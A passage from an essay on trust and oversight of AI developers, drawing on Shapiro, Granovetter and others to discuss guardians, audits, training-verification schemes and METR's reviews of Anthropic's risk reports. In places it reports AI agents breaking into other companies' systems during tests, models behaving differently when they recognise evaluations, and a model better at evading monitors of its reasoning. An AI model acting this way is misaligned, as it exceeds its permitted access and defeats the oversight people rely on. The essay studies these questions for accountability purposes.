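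Someone with a chatbot subscription meets most of these conditions. The second doesn't hold if she uses the product every day, but that use teaches her about its answers and almost nothing about its safety tests. The sixth holds most clearly when a developer publishes a model's weights, because it can't recall the copies. A bank with a large contract is in a better position on nearly every condition.

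People who have never used the developer's products don't fit the role of principal so well, because they haven't handed anything over to an agent. They are more like people who live below a dam. If the developer has publicly promised to test its models for their sake, it has taken on something like an agent's role towards them. Otherwise, their only agents in the matter are the people who are supposed to control the developer on their behalf.

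### The guardians and their AI counterparts

Shapiro calls these controllers the guardians of trust, a term that covers rules and arrangements as well as people. They copy what principals would do for themselves if they could. Rules replace contracts, selection and policing replace choosing and watching someone you know, and insurance spreads risk. Governments, private businesses and associations of principals all provide guardians. Agents often provide their own, because this attracts customers, keeps out competitors or protects the trade from the reputation of its worst members. Any of these motives could lead an AI developer to publish a safety framework.

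Procedural norms are rules about how an agent should do a job when nobody can specify the right result. The basic ones require agents to put their principals' interests first, disclose fully and honestly, and be competent. Because competence is hard to define, Shapiro settles for requiring that the agent followed the basic procedures of the role. Her example is a board that accepted a $688 million takeover offer after a two-hour meeting, apparently without researching it. The Delaware Supreme Court held the directors liable. Their failure to investigate the company's value was clear even without knowing what the company was worth.

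The norms for AI developers are weak. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve safety frameworks low marks, which suggests that there is not yet a standard practice against which a developer could be judged careless. Disclosure conventions are weak too. Shapiro quotes the journalist Frances FitzGerald as saying that newspaper readers can't be certain a story is true, but can be sure that the reporter interviewed certain people and asked certain questions. In the case of the release promise, readers of the September announcement couldn't even be sure that "passed" referred to the model on sale.

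Structural constraints are features of an organisation that make it difficult to break the rules. Companies separate functions so that a fraud needs several people, rotate staff to break up conspiracies, and have two people do the same work so that each might expose the other. They put outsiders on the board and make people in sensitive posts sell their shares. Plato went further and proposed that the guardians of his ideal city should have no families of their own.

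AI developers have some of these constraints. Anthropic's trustees, for example, are not allowed to have a financial interest in the company. But the people who decide on a release usually have a great deal to gain from it, and so may the testers if the company pays them partly in shares. Duplicated work would have helped with the manager's careless summary, because a second person who compared the press release with the engineer's report would have caught the mistake in minutes.

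The next kind of guardian decides who may become an agent. Shapiro bases her account on Max Weber, who asked how a charismatic leader's authority could pass to people who lacked his gifts. Leaders can name their successors, as professions do when they license new members. Gatekeepers can choose, as governments do when they approve a drug or a nuclear power station before anyone may use it, or candidates can train and pass examinations. Weber also described American Protestant congregations that investigated people before admitting them, so a membership certificate got a traveller credit from strangers who didn't share his faith.

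AI developers in the United States largely lack this guardian. Nobody needs a licence to train or release a powerful model, and no professional body can strike off the person who approves a bad one. Shapiro wondered why American society placed so many restrictions on becoming a doctor or lawyer and so few on becoming a child-care worker or owning a bank. AI developers now belong in the second group. The lack of a licence also weakens the controls that come after selection, because stopping a dishonest agent from practising is one of the harshest penalties a guardian can impose.

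Policing covers audits, surprise inspections, undercover work and complaints from clients and whistle-blowers. Who hires the police affects how much they can see. Kosher butchers pay for their own inspectors, who work inside the shop, while Consumer Reports sells its tests to the public and has to judge products from outside. Shapiro notes that guardians who work for principals rarely get into the places where agents make decisions, so they have to infer what happened from what they can observe.

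Both types exist for AI. Developers invite outside testers to examine some models before release, as butchers hire inspectors, but none of the twelve frameworks promised to let these testers report without interference. Researchers who score companies on their published documents are like Consumer Reports, except that they can't buy the company's release procedure, which is what they most want to test. At a few companies, internal channels for whistle-blowers are the strongest of these controls, at least on paper.

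Insurance and similar arrangements pay principals when all other controls have failed. Critics say that insured agents become careless. Others reply that insurers make good guardians because they lose money when clients are careless, so they set standards, inspect operations and demand better records. Insurance could work this way for ordinary business losses caused by AI. It is weakest for the dangers that the release promise addresses. Insurers have no past losses from which to price an AI-assisted biological attack, the claims might exceed an insurer's capital, and payment couldn't undo the deaths.

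Established fields have overlapping guardians, so if one fails, another may notice. For the American stock market, Shapiro lists entry requirements, compliance officers, the exchanges' own rules, auditors, state and federal regulators, insurance, and lawyers eager to sue. AI developers have counterparts to most of these, but much of what they have is voluntary or created by the developers themselves.

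### Whether controls replace trust

Granovetter denied that arrangements of this kind produce trust, and called them "a functional substitute for it". He was arguing against economists who held that people behave honestly because clever contracts and lines of authority make cheating not worthwhile. If that were the whole story, he argued, any rational person would look for a way round the arrangements, and business would be full of "ever more ingenious attempts at deceit". He thought the honesty we see comes mainly from personal relations. Strangers in a burning theatre stampede because none of them can be sure the others will walk, but family members in a burning house don't trample one another because they can count on each other.

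The prediction about evasion is serious for AI. If a developer cares only about passing two published tests, it has a reason to train a model to do well on them, whether or not that makes the model safer.

But Granovetter acknowledges that his alternative has its own dangers. People can embezzle only from those who trust them, and large-scale fraud needs a team whose members trust one another. In the diamond trade, where merchants seal deals with a handshake, one owner who was defrauding a finance company had an employee murdered for helping the investigators. Researchers at competing AI companies often know each other well. Their friendships may help the companies cooperate on safety, but could also make it easier to keep something from the public.

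Shapiro answers Granovetter in a footnote. She argues that a real substitute for trust would have to remove the dependence or the uncertainty almost entirely. Someone who learns to repair her own car no longer has to trust a mechanic, but someone who goes to a licensed mechanic still depends on him and can't be sure he will do the job well. Licences, inspections, threats and friendship all make people more willing to take that risk, so in Shapiro's view they all induce trust, and personal ties aren't very different from the rest.

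Seligman (2001), in *Trust and the Changing Terms of Social Solidarity*, is closer to Granovetter. He distinguishes confidence, which comes from knowing what to expect, from trust, which people need when they don't know. He credits Lenin with the remark that trust is good but control is much better. On this view, an inspector gives people confidence, and to that extent they can do without trust.

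Much of this disagreement is about what the word "trust" means. In 1987, Shapiro complained of a "confusing potpourri" of definitions. In *The Grammar of Trust*, Shapiro (2012) reviewed how scholars' ideas developed over the next 25 years. Shapiro reports that one index listed more than 46,000 articles on trust from that period, compared with fewer than 4,500 from the previous hundred years.

It helps here to distinguish reliance from trust. Shapiro is right that controls don't end the public's reliance on an AI developer. Even with a government inspector in the building, the company still builds the model, runs the tests and makes many decisions the inspector never sees. Granovetter and Seligman are also right that people can feel safe because of the inspector without thinking well of the company. These people now place most of their trust, in the sense that allows for betrayal, in the inspector.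 She has committed to look carefully and report honestly, so if she takes a bribe, the public can accuse her of betrayal as well as unreliability.

A little evidence suggests that some controls make people more trusting in general. In a survey experiment in *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust* (2015), people who recalled their feedback scores on eBay, the online marketplace, became more trusting and more trustworthy. The study attributes its results to the diffuse way reputation works, so they may not carry over to a more targeted control such as an inspection. The criminologist Braithwaite hopes for a broader effect, arguing that if a society builds enough distrust into its institutions, people can safely trust each other more in daily life.

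### A public that doesn't have to look

Knowles and Richards propose applying this kind of arrangement to AI. They say earlier researchers imagined a user who examines a system, forms a belief about it, decides whether to take the risk, and acts. Members of the public can't do any of this, because they lack the expertise, often don't know they are dealing with AI, and can't refuse it. They can instead trust "AI-as-an-institution", by which Knowles and Richards mean the rules companies have to follow and the means of enforcing them, not the companies themselves.

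According to an account based on the work of the sociologist Anthony Giddens, an institution needs three things. The first is symbols that people understand, such as the white coat that tells patients its wearer is a doctor. The second is norms, which become visible when someone suffers for breaking them. The third is people with enough power to enforce those norms, who are themselves subject to checks. In 2021, there was an "avalanche" of ethical principles for AI, but hardly any explained how to put them into practice. Companies had begun to document their models, but voluntarily and mainly for their own use. Existing laws against discrimination and unsafe products applied to AI, but were hard to enforce because nobody could easily see how a system had reached its decision.

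Knowles and Richards propose that companies document each system in a standard form, expert auditors examine the documents, and the authorities act on the findings. These decisions would build up into something like case law, so later auditors could compare a new system with ones already judged trustworthy or harmful. Ordinary people wouldn't read the documents and would need only "the sanction of authority", meaning its approval. Knowles and Richards think that explaining a model's inner workings to the public would reduce trust, because it would imply that people have to judge for themselves. They would rather see regulators announce that they had found and removed a harmful system.

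Part of what they asked for now exists. The European Union has passed its AI Act, and in 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. There are more rules to enforce than in 2021, but the expert auditors with access and authority are still mostly a plan.

The public may not respond as Knowles and Richards expect. Their thesis is that people distrust AI because they sense that nobody is in charge of it, but an announcement that regulators had removed a harmful system might just as easily make people wonder how many others were still in use. Shapiro had said that nobody understood how scandals affect people's willingness to trust. Still, Knowles and Richards do not want to persuade people to trust AI regardless. They say the public has good reason not to trust it without real accountability. Under their proposal, people would rely on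 auditors instead of judging AI systems themselves, but they can't judge the auditors either.

### Who guards the guardians?

Shapiro's most troubling point is that guardians are agents too. They know more than their principals, work out of sight, and need discretion that they can abuse. An auditor may get half its revenue from the client it audits, so an honest bad report can be "corporate suicide". A good deal of evidence from other industries bears on whether AI auditors would face the same pressure. Even an honest inspector with nothing to fear may be unable to find a fraud that clever managers have hidden.

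Guardians can also make fraud easier. Some swindlers seek out an inspection or a licence, hoping for an incompetent inspector, because a pass helps sales. Shapiro describes sellers of doubtful shares who told investors that their money was insured by "Fidelity Fiduciary Guaranteed Trust Insurance, Inc.", whose logo resembled that of the federal body that insures bank deposits. The insurer had no assets, and the swindlers often ran it themselves. Even very cautious people were fooled, because insurance was what they looked for. An AI developer could legally do something similar by advertising the approval of an unknown testing firm that had seen very little.

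Shapiro answers the question of who guards the guardians with "Trust does." When guardians fail, people appoint more guardians to watch them, and these also need watching. She compares this to throwing good money after bad.

### What tighter rules cost

Each new layer of control also makes agents less useful. Shapiro quotes William Ruckelshaus, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency and complained that Congress assumed the agency would administer laws unfairly, and so wrote them in a way that left it too little discretion to protect the environment sensibly. A sociologist told a conference of accountants that controls strict enough to prevent all embezzlement would also prevent most business. Rotating staff breaks up conspiracies, but it also moves people just as they have learned the job. Liability can make doctors order needless tests. It can also lead people in authority to insulate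 themselves from bad news, as an AI developer would if its lawyers discouraged engineers from writing down their worries.

She compares the choice to a trade-off between two errors in statistics. A test can raise a false alarm (a type I error) or miss something real (a type II error), and for a given test, making one less likely makes the other more likely. Similarly, tight rules for agents stop some good conduct, while loose rules permit some bad conduct.

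A stricter pass mark on a safety test keeps more dangerous AI models off the market, but it also keeps out more harmless ones. Blocking a harmless model delays it by some months, while approving a dangerous one may lead to deaths, so there is a good case for strictness when the dangers are gravest. Only a better test could reduce both kinds of error at once.

Shapiro's worry goes beyond where to set the mark, because principals also need agents to use their judgement about things the principals couldn't foresee. Suppose that in August the company's testers noticed a third danger that neither of the published tests covered. A company that followed its promise to the letter would release the model anyway. The public would want the company to go beyond its promise here, but wouldn't want it to release a model that had failed a test because it judged the failure unimportant. Shapiro says principals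 both hope and fear that agents won't take their instructions too literally. One partial answer for AI is a rule that lets a developer use its judgement to add precautions but not to drop them.

### Whether the regress can stop

An uncertified auditor who examines a model still makes it somewhat harder for the developer to lie, and someone who certifies the auditor makes it somewhat harder again. The regress of guardians is therefore not vicious, as it would be if each guardian were worthless until another had certified him, because then nobody could reasonably rely on anyone. Shapiro writes of an "inflationary spiral", but admits that people go on trusting strangers and that the whole system keeps running.

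Each successive layer can also require less trust. A developer makes thousands of decisions in building a model. An inspector who only has to confirm that the model on sale is the one that was tested makes very few, and a second inspector could repeat her work in an afternoon. Judging whether the testers had tried hard enough to make the model misbehave would take far more discretion, so the regress is a real difficulty there.

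Guardians can watch each other, or their principals can watch them, so not every guardian needs another above it. Lie-Panis (2026), in *Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians*, takes the second view, arguing that institutions work because the people who run them care about their reputations in the community, so "the guarded guard the guardians". But reputation only deters misconduct that someone can see, and Lie-Panis asks who could see someone break the closure of a mountain or harvest out of season. Hardly anyone outside an AI company could see it skip a safety test, or see that an auditor had missed this.

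Several guardians are much better than one if they fail independently. If each of three guardians has a 30 per cent chance of missing a false announcement, all three will miss it only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 per cent of the time. But suppose they all rely on the developer's records, and there is a 20 per cent chance that those records would deceive anyone. The chance that all three miss it is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.027, or about 22 per cent, and adding more guardians could not bring it below 20 per cent. For checking an AI developer's claims, a second source of information would therefore be more useful than a fourth auditor.

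It is easier to keep guardians independent when they want different things. Brennan (2000), in *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem*, quotes David Hume's advice that in designing a constitution "every man ought to be supposed a knave" who acts only in his own interest. Checks and balances don't need an honest guardian at the top if each knave gains by exposing the others. Lawyers who sue over stock market misconduct are guardians of this sort, because they make money by finding what an auditor might prefer not to find.

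The possible guardians of an AI developer differ both in what they can see and in what they want:

| Guardian | What it can see | Whether it gains by exposing a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | A great deal | Rarely, and they may lose their jobs |
| Testers whom the developer pays | What the developer shows them | No, and they may lose a client |
| Competing developers | Very little | Yes, unless it leads to stricter rules for all of them |
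| Journalists | What their sources tell them | Yes |
| Insurers | What the policy lets them inspect | Yes, if they find it before they have to pay |
| Victims' lawyers | A great deal, once a court orders disclosure | Yes, but only after someone has been hurt |
| Government inspectors | Whatever the law allows | It depends on what the government wants |

Most people who can see inside the company before a release have reason to keep quiet about problems, while most who would gladly report them lack access. Adding more guardians of either sort wouldn't help much. The overlap that protects investors would protect the public only if someone had both access and a reason to find fault. Whistle-blower protection makes it less risky for employees to speak up, and a right of inspection would give access to insurers, who have a reason to find fault.

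Who pays the guardians also matters. Shapiro mentions a bond-rating firm that charged investors for its ratings, while its competitors charged the companies they rated. Its president said of those competitors that "sometimes you've got to wonder". Investors can pay for such a service because each of them has money at stake and knows it. The people an AI model might harm don't know that they are among those at risk, so no firm can charge them for inspections. A government could use taxes to pay inspectors on their behalf, but it may also be one of the developer's most eager customers.

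## What outsiders can verify about an AI developer

An inspector with full access to an AI company could quickly settle some questions, such as which version of a model the company tested. But she couldn't establish whether the company will keep its next promise, because it hasn't yet kept or broken it. The access outsiders need therefore depends on which of the developer's claims they want to check.

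### Facts, forecasts and intentions

The easiest claims to check are about the model itself. In the release promise, the company claims that its model passed two tests. Outsiders who have the model, the tests and the pass marks can rerun the tests without relying on the company's honesty. But a pass proves less than a failure. A single break-in to the practice network shows that the model can do it, whereas after fifty unsuccessful attempts a more skilful tester might still succeed. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that such recognition may be more common than the company believes.

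Claims about what the company did are harder to check because past events can't be repeated. To confirm that the company tested the September version before announcing the result, an inspector would read logs and messages and interview the testers. The company wrote most of those records and decides where to keep them. Even if every record it hands over is genuine, the inspector may not learn of an earlier test that the model failed.

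Even the company may not know everything its records contain. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had accessed other organisations' computer systems without permission during cybersecurity tests, and on July 30 it disclosed three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, which staff came across in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and the companies that build them. Staff then found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic went on to search roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. An outsider who had checked the July statement by examining the three disclosed incidents would not have learned that a fourth was missing.

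OpenAI's disclosure that month was incomplete too. At the end of July, it acknowledged that AI agents it was running had broken into other companies' systems. METR investigated the attack on one of them, Hugging Face, and published a report in August. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that METR's report showed the situation was much worse than OpenAI's first announcements had implied. They argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so they are hardly neutral, but readers can check this claim for themselves. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that METR published enough of its evidence for a careful reader to interpret it about as well as she can. Outsiders therefore confirmed that the break-ins had happened, but did not confirm OpenAI's initial suggestion of how serious they were.

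A company that says a model is fit to release is making a forecast. The two tests in the release promise measure what the model can do, but the danger also depends on who uses it, how hard they try and what else might stop them. Outsiders can check the facts and reasoning behind the forecast, but they can't observe the risk itself. They would learn very little from a year without a disaster about whether the yearly risk was 1 per cent or 10 per cent, because such a year would be 99 per cent likely in the first case and 90 per cent likely in the second.

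Anthropic's August report contains forecasts of this kind. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developer didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". Unless a company ties such words to numbers, it is hard to say what would prove them wrong. One of the eight claims supporting the rating is that the company has considered the threats well enough. An outsider could refute that claim by thinking of an important threat the company had missed, but no inspection could confirm it.

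Cotra thinks that most of what companies say about losing control of AI is "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on alignment tests only because it was trained to do so. Cotra would like outside investigators to spend less effort verifying companies' arguments and more producing their own evidence.

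A promise also implies that the company intends to keep it. No document could confirm that intention, though outsiders might find an email that disproves it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints a reply to a critic in which Dario Amodei lists things Anthropic did for safety at a commercial cost. For example, it had a powerful new class of models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Outsiders can check the dates, but as Mowshowitz notes, Amodei himself points out that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each decision on the list.

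Outsiders can sometimes check a developer's conduct when they can't verify its intentions. For example, an inspector can verify that a company tested its new model properly, even though nobody could verify beforehand that it meant to. If she does this before the model is released, the public loses little by not having known what the company intended.

### What an audit would cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes that auditors verify a company's claims about safety and security, and also judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The second task is necessary because a careless company's claims can all be true. If the pass mark for the weapons test was too low, for example, the September announcement could be accurate even though the model was dangerous.

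The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended harmful behaviour; the theft of models or users' data; and social harms, such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company and not just its products, because a model can do harm even if the company uses it only internally, and because a company can mishandle the results of a good test. In the case where a manager shortened "the August version passed" to "the model passed", auditors who looked only at the test would have found an accurate result and missed the fault, which was in how results reached the chief executive.

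This requires much more access than outsiders usually get. The proposal would let auditors interview staff and study how the models work internally, how the company trains them, how it divides computing power among projects, and what its records show about its decisions. To protect trade secrets, some auditors might read sensitive material only on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system might read material too sensitive even for that and give the auditors a summary. If the developer supplied that system, the auditors would need to check it as well.

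The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much confidence an audit would provide. Level 1 matches the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. The proposal recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for those closest to the state of the art.

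Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter. That is a much higher standard than finding mistakes, because a dishonest company may keep a second set of records. Auditors would therefore need evidence that the company could neither have faked nor left out. They might need a way to know what its chips had been doing without relying on its logs, proof that the model they examined was the one customers used, and freedom to choose their own samples. The proposal calls for research and trials to make audits at the top levels possible and affordable.

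Audit findings may also become misleading within days, because companies constantly adjust their models and the software around them. Under the proposal, auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding and treat the finding as void once an assumption no longer holds. They would review slow-changing areas such as governance at intervals, look again after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest. By this rule, a certificate for the August version of the model would have lapsed when the company replaced that version, and nobody could have quoted it in the September announcement.

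### Fixing the records before choosing the sample

A tax inspector who asks a dishonest trader for his receipts from March gives him a chance to forge them. The inspector would do better to make him seal the whole year's receipts first, and then pick a month at random. Computer scientists have designed similar schemes for AI training. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes one for organisations that pay another firm to adapt an existing model for them and want to check that the firm did the work as ordered.

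Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, each calculated from a batch of data. In this scheme, the customer first publishes the whole recipe, including the starting model, the data and the rules for each step. The firm carries out the training and saves the weights at regular intervals. It then computes a digital fingerprint of these records, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single number in them. The firm posts the fingerprint on a blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can secretly alter. This commits the firm to one version of the records without requiring it to publish them.

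The intervals that a committee of checkers will open are chosen at random only at this point. For each one, the committee takes the saved weights from the start of the interval, repeats the training and compares its results with the firm's. The results rarely match exactly because different chips round numbers slightly differently, so Su and colleagues ran honest training on a range of chips to measure how far results normally drift apart. The committee rejects anything outside that margin. It compares gradients, which determine how each step changes the weights, because a difference is easier to hide in the weights themselves.

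In experiments, the method caught every instance of four kinds of cheating, including skipping some of the data and using less precise arithmetic, which takes less computing. Attackers who knew the margin and stayed within it could not make the model behave as they wanted. In one test, keeping records only every 2,000 steps cut storage almost 2,000-fold, and the whole scheme added 14.3 per cent to the computing work.

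Sampling is much better at finding widespread cheating than rare cheating. Suppose a training run has 1,000 intervals and the committee opens 20 of them. If the firm cheated in 100 intervals, each draw has about a 90 per cent chance of missing them, and the chance that all 20 miss is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, so the committee would catch the firm about 88 per cent of the time. If the firm cheated in only one interval, the committee would have a 2 per cent chance of opening it. A firm that cheats to save money has to do it often, but someone who wants to plant a hidden fault may not. The scheme includes a deposit, which the firm loses if the committee catches it, and this is meant to make up for the low chance of finding rare cheating.

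Su and colleagues set out what they have to assume:

- Nobody can alter the posted fingerprint, or find different records that would match it.
- The firm can't predict which intervals the committee will open.
- Most members of the committee are honest and follow the procedure.
- Whoever measured the normal drift between chips did so honestly.
- The firm keeps its records and produces the ones the committee asks for.
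- Everyone involved does whatever pays best.

Cryptography gives good grounds for the assumption about fingerprints, but mathematics cannot show that most of a committee is honest. If the firm bribed three of the five members, the scheme would certify whatever the firm liked. The customer therefore has to trust a majority of the checkers instead of the firm. That may be better, since a conspiracy of three is harder to arrange and keep secret than a decision by one.

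The scheme would need major changes before anyone could use it on a developer's own training. The customer in *OVIG* writes the recipe, so the committee knows what should have happened, but nobody outside a developer decides how it trains its next model. The committee also has to see the data and weights from the intervals it opens, which are among the things a developer guards most closely. Even a perfect result would show only that the company had followed its recipe, which could still produce a dangerous model.

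A simpler use of the same idea would help more with the release promise. On the day of the tests, the company could post a fingerprint of the model's weights. In September, an inspector could compute the fingerprint of the model on the company's servers. If the two fingerprints differed, the company would have to explain why it was selling a different version from the one it had fingerprinted. The inspector would still have to confirm that these were the servers customers were using and that the testers had tested the fingerprinted weights.

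### What a clean audit is worth

Most audits will be less exact than a comparison of two codes, and even honest auditors may miss a serious failure. A clean result should reassure people more when the audit is more likely to catch such failures.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a developer has a serious failure that outsiders don't know about, and that an audit raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the cases where nothing is wrong. Of 1,000 such developers, 100 would have a hidden failure, and the audit would clear 855 of the other 900. If the audit catches 80 per cent of failures, it also clears 20 of the 100 developers that have one, for a total of 875 clean audits. The chance of a hidden failure after a clean audit is then 20/875, or 2.3 per cent. If the audit catches only 30 per cent of failures, it clears 70 of the 100, and the chance is 70/925, or 7.6 per cent.

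In general, if p is the chance of a failure before the audit, c the share of failures it catches and f the rate of false alarms, then the chance of a failure after a clean result is

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The stronger audit cuts the original 10 per cent chance by more than three-quarters, and the weaker one cuts it by less than a quarter. An audit that caught only 5 per cent of failures would leave the chance at 10 per cent, because it would also flag 5 per cent of cases where nothing was wrong.

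Yet a developer could announce any of these results by saying "independent auditors found no serious problems". If readers think the strong audit and the weak one are equally likely, they should put the chance of a hidden failure at 5 per cent. A developer that paid for a strong audit therefore has a good reason to show how strong it was, while one that paid for a weak audit has a reason to be vague.

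Even a weak audit deserves attention when it reports a failure. The weak audit would flag about 75 of the 1,000 developers, and 30 of those, or 40 per cent, would really have a failure. Of the developers flagged by the strong audit, 64 per cent would have one.

The catch rate is the hardest number to know. Auditors could estimate it by having someone plant faults for them to find, as airports do when they test their scanners with fake weapons. But the real failures may be of a kind nobody thought to plant. Catch rates may also be falling as models become harder to monitor. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports OpenAI's finding that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

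### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outsiders have begun to do some of this work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the danger from AI agents working inside those companies. METR has since examined parts of Anthropic's August report, whose public version is 186 pages long.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, assesses Anthropic's claim that the risk from misalignment was low. METR based the review solely on the internal version of the report. It called the review "relatively lightweight" and explained that Anthropic had engaged it before announcing a new arrangement that would give evaluators more information. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication, but it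 redacted nothing. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments without altering any conclusion.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low in July. But it thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. In the calculation above, METR started from a low chance of disaster and didn't think Anthropic's checks had a high enough catch rate to lower it much further.

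A model that is safe because it isn't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm becomes less safe with every improvement. If its safety comes from the developer training it well and watching it closely, its successor may be safe for the same reason.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, METR thought that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read all 186 pages of the public report could have overestimated the monitoring, and only someone with access to the internal report could have corrected the mistake.

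METR had once before agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but rejected its argument. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had judged the risk very low, based partly on an internal survey about the use of the model. METR found the survey too small and its questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anyone could have spotted the missing answer in the completed survey, but not in Anthropic's summary.

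METR had much deeper access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tests very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. This conclusion was made public, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

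Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make it "harder for others to check METR's work". In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the evidence was commercially sensitive and would have given other developers a roadmap for going faster, increasing the risks METR was worried about. That is a respectable reason, but a company could give it whether or not the evidence was embarrassing, and only METR is in a position to tell whether it was.

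In one case, outsiders can partly see what difference the private material made. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic's public report in August said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. A fact-checker who saw only the central estimate would have passed the public statement, which was defensible but left out how close to two the company thought the figure was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion to its November assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models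 was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had secured the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted something, and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. This matters because readers can't allow for missing information they don't know about. But an evaluator gets such terms only if the company agrees to them. Anthropic says it now lets six METR evaluators visit its offices and talk to its researchers almost as if they worked there, but Mother Jones notes that companies still decide whether to grant this kind of access.

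Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge it for themselves and a company can't get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. She accepts that outsiders will generally still have to trust evaluators not to lie. When a company redacts most of the important evidence, outsiders also have to trust the evaluators' interpretation of it.

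## Whether the auditors can be relied on

A developer usually chooses the evaluators who see its private evidence, and sometimes it also pays them.

A company that hires its own auditor can replace one who reports bad news. An auditor who wants more work therefore has a reason to be lenient even if nobody offers a bribe, and a reputation for leniency attracts other clients with something to hide. Competition makes this worse, because careful measurement costs money and a client who only wants a pass will choose the cheapest auditor.

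### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether different incentives would make auditors more honest. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state's High Court had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the study normally hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited in three seasons each year, measured the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

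Many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. The rules nonetheless looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

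The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. Of these, 240 went on hiring auditors as before, and a random draw put the other 233 under a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
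3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these repeat checks. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also checked some plants audited under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the limit for particles in chimney gas, with nearly three-quarters of the plants just below it. The colleges found 59 per cent over the limit. An auditor inventing a reading would have reason to choose one just under the limit, because the plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean.

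Across all the pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80 per cent, to roughly one reading in twenty. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system. The improvement therefore did not come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

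Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator treated violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where a plant was only slightly over. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to cut their pollution, even when auditors reported it honestly.

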